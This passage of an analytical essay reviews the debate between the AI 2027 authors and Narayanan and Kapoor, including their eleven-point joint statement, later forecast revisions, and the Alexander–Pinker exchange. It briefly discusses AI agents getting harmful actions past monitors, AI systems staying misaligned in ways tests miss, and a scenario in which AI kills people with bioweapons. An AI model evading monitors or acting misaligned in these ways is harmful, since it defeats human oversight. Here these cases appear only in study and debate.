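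A defender of control can blame OpenAI's carelessness, as LeCun does, but that is somewhat at odds with the claim that control isn't particularly hard. Independent testers could settle more of the dispute by measuring how often each new generation of agents gets harmful actions past the best monitors of its time. If the rate stayed low as the agents improved, that would be good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor, while a steady rise would favor Alexander.

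## What the two sides could sign together, and which formats helped

Besides exchanging essays in 2025, some people from the two camps met to look for claims they could all sign. They published eleven claims in November 2025.

### How the joint statement came about

The two sides had recorded three debates by the time the AI Futures Project replied to the Princeton essay. Kokotajlo had debated Kapoor and Narayanan separately, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had debated Kapoor. One debate between the camps left too little time to discuss the questions their disagreement depended on, according to *On different worldviews*, a blog post by someone who leans toward Narayanan and Kapoor.

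In a podcast discussion, perhaps one of these three, Kokotajlo conceded a point about his 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like*. Narayanan and Kapoor consider its forecasts about the technology "eerily accurate" but think its forecasts about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and Kokotajlo agreed. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can extrapolate technical progress much better than they can predict what society will do with it. But the accurate technical forecasts also give readers a reason to listen when Kokotajlo forecasts more technical progress.

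In July 2025 CSET hosted a two-day workshop attended by Kapoor, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, and Thomas Larsen, another co-author of *AI 2027*. They looked for near-term claims on which they strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement from his conversations there, at a conference called the Curve, and elsewhere. The others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Asterisk published the result as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Kokotajlo, Lifland, and Larsen signed for one side, and Narayanan and Kapoor for the other. Alexander, who had worked on both *AI 2027* and the reply to the Princeton essay, did not sign.

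Two months earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had explained why it is hard to find a "middle ground" between the two views. The statement is consistent with this, because its signatories agreed about the next few years but still held very different views of the long run.

### The eleven points

The first five points are mainly forecasts, and the other six are mainly about policy.

| | What they agreed on | What they still disagreed about |
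|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before strong AGI, AI is a normal technology | Whether it stops being normal somewhat earlier |
| 2 | Strong AGI would not be normal if it came within a decade | Whether a laboratory can build it without long feedback from the real world |
| 3 | AI will soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks | How much high scores reveal about real work |
| 4 | AI may still fail at simple tasks in 2029, and strong AGI will probably not arrive before then | Whether developers will fix the failures within about ten years or much later |
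| 5 | AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet | Whether something far bigger will quickly follow |
| 6 | Alignment is unsolved, and nobody should rely on it alone | Whether other controls would work on strong AGI |
| 7 | Current AI must not control critical systems | Whether people might hand over such control once they can show that an AI is safe |
| 8 | Developers should accept audits and be open about safety | Nothing stated |
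| 9 | Governments need the expertise to track AI | Nothing stated |
| 10 | The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | Nothing stated |
| 11 | A secret burst of rapid AI progress would be dangerous | Whether self-improvement would cause such a burst at all |

Both sides conceded the most on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor, who had written that control doesn't seem particularly hard, signed a statement that AI systems will continue to be misaligned on the current path, often in ways that tests miss. The *AI 2027* team, who expect control to fail against superhuman AI, agreed that people should develop controls that work even if alignment remains unsolved. All five advise treating every AI system as possibly misaligned and giving none enough power to cause a catastrophe.

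Other points required much less. Hardly anyone in either camp opposes government expertise, and "generally good" allows for almost any number of exceptions.

### Whether the agreement about strong AGI is only a definition

Part of the agreement on the first two points follows from how the signatories define strong AGI, though it looks like their biggest achievement because they seem to have settled when each side's picture applies. They define strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, faster and cheaper. Workers who lose one task to such a system can't move to another, because the system does that one better too, so it would almost by definition not be a normal technology. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) thinks the same is true of the whole dispute, because whether people expect any jobs to be left follows almost tautologically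 from whether they believe AI can do everything a human can do.

The claim that AI is normal until strong AGI has more content. The signatories expect that people who lose a task will probably find another, that AI will speed up AI research but not dramatically, and that AI won't work alone for long periods. All of these expectations could prove false without strong AGI. Suppose an AI that isn't strong AGI can do 95% of the work in some office job. One person could then do the remaining work of twenty, so the other nineteen would keep their jobs only if demand grew about twentyfold. The *AI 2027* side allows for something like this in a footnote, writing that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI.

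The signatories also didn't define "dramatically". METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed could count for or against them.

Still, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in the statement that their view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. In September 2025 they had told readers that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should count as evidence about their thesis.

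The test has a gap, though. Suppose a company builds such a system in 2030 and uses it only for its own research. *AI 2027* would treat this as the start of its scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the company has not deployed the system, or even that it isn't strong AGI yet, because they think whether a system is AGI depends partly on its environment. The two sides would have a much better test if they agreed now on how to classify that case.

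### How the forecasts have held up

The forecast about science has been the least accurate. The signatories expected that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) points out that within a year of that forecast, an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November 2026, though a mathematician worked with Claude on it.

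The forecast failed for mathematics more than two years before its date. Few people in 2025 would have described a machine that solves a Millennium Prize problem as unable to make discoveries, so the signatories would have a weak case if they replied that mathematics is not science. They could better reply that people chose these problems and knew in advance what a solution would look like. When Kapoor's group gave agents open-ended questions in AI research, the agents made no substantial progress. The forecast may therefore still hold for research in which an AI has to choose its own questions or run experiments.

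Underestimating AI progress was a common mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found the same pattern as in the 2022 tournament: AI experts underestimated progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

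The benchmark forecast looks much better. The signatories thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would outscore the best humans on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. The deadline hasn't passed, and a claim that something is possible is hard to refute, but AI is moving in that direction. Kapoor and colleagues describe rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to verify and a "growing chasm" between these and open-ended tasks. The signatories predicted roughly this, saying that high scores could coexist with everyday failures.

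Their example of an everyday failure was booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They said that none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't do this reliably at the end of 2029. A human travel agent may pick an inconvenient time but won't book a flight to London by accident. The example shows why high average accuracy isn't enough. If a booking takes 20 steps, an AI agent that gets each step right 99.5% of the time and never notices its mistakes will complete only about 90% of bookings correctly. To fail just once in a thousand bookings, it could make only about one mistake in 20,000 steps.

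Narayanan said in his July 2026 keynote that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where mistakes have serious consequences, and running without human help. An agent that people trusted to book any trip unsupervised would come close to having all three. The flight forecast will be hard to score, since "none of us would be that surprised" is consistent with either outcome. It would have been more informative if each signatory had given a separate probability.

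### Who has changed their mind since

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues have revised their forecasts repeatedly, in both directions. They set the scenario in *AI 2027* (2025) in the single year they considered most likely. Their medians, the dates by which they gave strong AGI an even chance, were later, at 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland and Larsen. By the time of the joint statement, the medians had moved to 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen.

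Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, brought forward their forecasts of when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming, a milestone they call "automated coder". Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the length of software task that AI can complete was doubling faster than he had thought.

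In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a simple way to make such forecasts. Let *u* be how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo estimated that *u* was 2, that *u* − 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a *u* of 20. So *u* − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

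5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months

and gives May 2028. The weak point is the starting value. A METR study had found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought these were too low, partly because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 would delay the result to spring 2030. Anthropic's employees put their own speed-up at about 4, but Lifland and colleagues think they probably overestimate it.

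The largest revision came on November 10, 2026, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their estimates of the chance that AI capable of automating all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, presumably holds one of the higher estimates. If so, he no longer accepts the shared forecast that strong AGI will probably not arrive before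 2029.

Narayanan and Kapoor have moved less, though they now give more weight to self-improvement. METR's report might not persuade them, for good reason. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the report concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect slow progress usually doubt the next step, from an excellent AI researcher to an AI that is excellent at everything, because that may require data from outside the laboratory. Narayanan made the same distinction in July by comparing the situation to explorers sailing to Hawaii, who need only one name for the islands from far away but have to tell them apart as they get closer. He considers it a mistake to treat AGI and superintelligence as near-automatic results of self-improvement.

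Risk proponents disagree among themselves too. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility.

The signatories ended their statement by promising metrics that would help show which future is coming. They do not seem to have produced a joint set yet, though each side has developed its own measures. Lifland's group tracks the speed of programming and AI research, while Kapoor's group tests agents on open-ended projects. The most useful joint metric would probably measure the step Tadepalli describes, for instance by checking whether better AI research quickly improves performance in fields where AI companies have little data.

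The eleven points of the policy agreement also don't help a government decide whether to slow or pause AI development, which is now the most urgent question for one side. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. On the same day, Kapoor and his colleagues criticized people who see slower AI progress as the main way to keep society safe. In their view, such people share the industry's mistaken belief that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle in society.

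### The letters between Alexander and Pinker

Alexander tried a more combative format on September 20, 2026, when he challenged Steven Pinker, a Harvard cognitive scientist who considers most AI doom scenarios "preposterous", to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He thought formal debates reduce a complicated issue to two sides, reward clever put-downs, turn into contests for dominance and depend on who is in the audience. In the only one he had taken part in, which his side won, Malcolm Gladwell began by calling his hair effeminate. Pinker also thought people should bet on predictions they can check, not on who persuades an audience.

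In his reply on October 6, Alexander agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth, but said that finding it had not been his purpose. He considered Pinker's public writing on AI dishonorable and wanted to read it back to him on stage. He then answered Pinker's arguments in writing.

Pinker's first argument is that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine. He says that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replied with a simpler argument:

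1. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word.
2. Later models will be more intelligent still.
3. Progress will level off eventually, but nobody has a good reason to think it will do so before AI passes the human level.

Alexander supported this with Pinker's past statements. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two, but GPT-4 could do it. In 2023 he doubted that chatbots would improve exponentially. The written format suits this kind of argument because Alexander could reproduce the dated passages for readers to check, whereas a theater audience would have had to take his word for them.

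Alexander also argued that abilities are correlated in AI, as they are in people and animals, because the models that are best at translation are also best at sonnets and forecasting. This is weaker evidence of a single underlying ability than it seems, because separate improvements can also produce a correlation. Cars, for example, have become faster, safer and more efficient over the decades for different reasons. But Alexander doesn't need to show that there is a single ability, because if every important skill keeps improving, it hardly matters whether the improvements share a cause.

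Pinker argues that knowledge requires experiments, as do Narayanan and Kapoor. The record of past models is less useful for judging this claim, but the claim is more about the speed of progress than its limit.

Pinker's answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), came out on November 23 and takes most of an hour to read. Pinker opens with the passage in *AI 2027* where an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and observes that 2027 is about six weeks away. He fairly notes that its authors' median forecasts were later, though Lifland's group had moved its forecasts toward 2027 less than two weeks before.

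*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) is a satirical verdict in the voice of Rand, who finds "more evasion than quarrel". By this account, Alexander and Pinker both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it but not ban it. If so, they could have written their shared position in a page and spent the rest of their effort on the remaining disagreement. The joint statement took roughly this approach.

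### Which formats worked better

The table judges the main exchanges by three of the signs of advance.

| Exchange | Format | Isolated a disputed premise? | Answered objections? | Produced a test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, Russell and others, 2019 | Social media thread | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Munk Debate, 2023 | Stage debate | Hardly | Sometimes | LeCun's bet against language models |
| Princeton essay and the AI Futures reply, 2025 | Essay and rebuttal | Partly | Some of them | The forecasting prediction |
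| Cotra and Narayanan, 2025 | Published conversation | Yes | Usually | Observations that would move Narayanan |
| Joint statement, 2025 | Joint drafting | Yes | Not its purpose | Loosely worded forecasts with dates |

The formats differ most in how quickly someone can correct a misunderstanding. In an essay, a misreading can stand for weeks and prompt a separate rebuttal, as happened when the two sides argued about the limits of forecasting. In a conversation, the other person can object at once, and Cotra could keep asking Narayanan what would change his mind until he answered. Joint drafting is stricter still, because nobody will sign a sentence that misdescribes their view. On a stage, speakers can also correct each other, but they have little time and are mainly addressing the audience. The Facebook thread was bad-tempered, but outsiders could join, and they contributed some of its best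 points.

Joint drafting encourages vagueness, because five people can more easily agree to sign a vaguer sentence. The statement shows several signs of this, such as "big deal" and "possible". The signatories could also record a disagreement and move on, so they never had to answer each other's objections. The conversation with Cotra was better at getting objections answered, but it didn't produce a text that both sides had approved. A group that wanted both could hold the conversation first and then draft.

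These conclusions rest on a few exchanges between people who chose to take part. People willing to spend months on a joint text were probably already more patient with their opponents, and LeCun, who took part in both the thread and the stage debate, did not help draft the statement. The subjects also differed, and it is easier to agree about benchmarks in 2028 than about human extinction.

The fairest comparison is between the essays and the joint statement, since some of the same people wrote both within a few months. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the other side mostly talked past them, and by November they had signed eleven points with three of its members. But Alexander worked on the reply and not on the statement, and the earlier debates and essays may have laid much of the groundwork. Carlini, who belonged to neither team, wrote the first draft, so the statement's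 success may owe as much to a good go-between as to the format.
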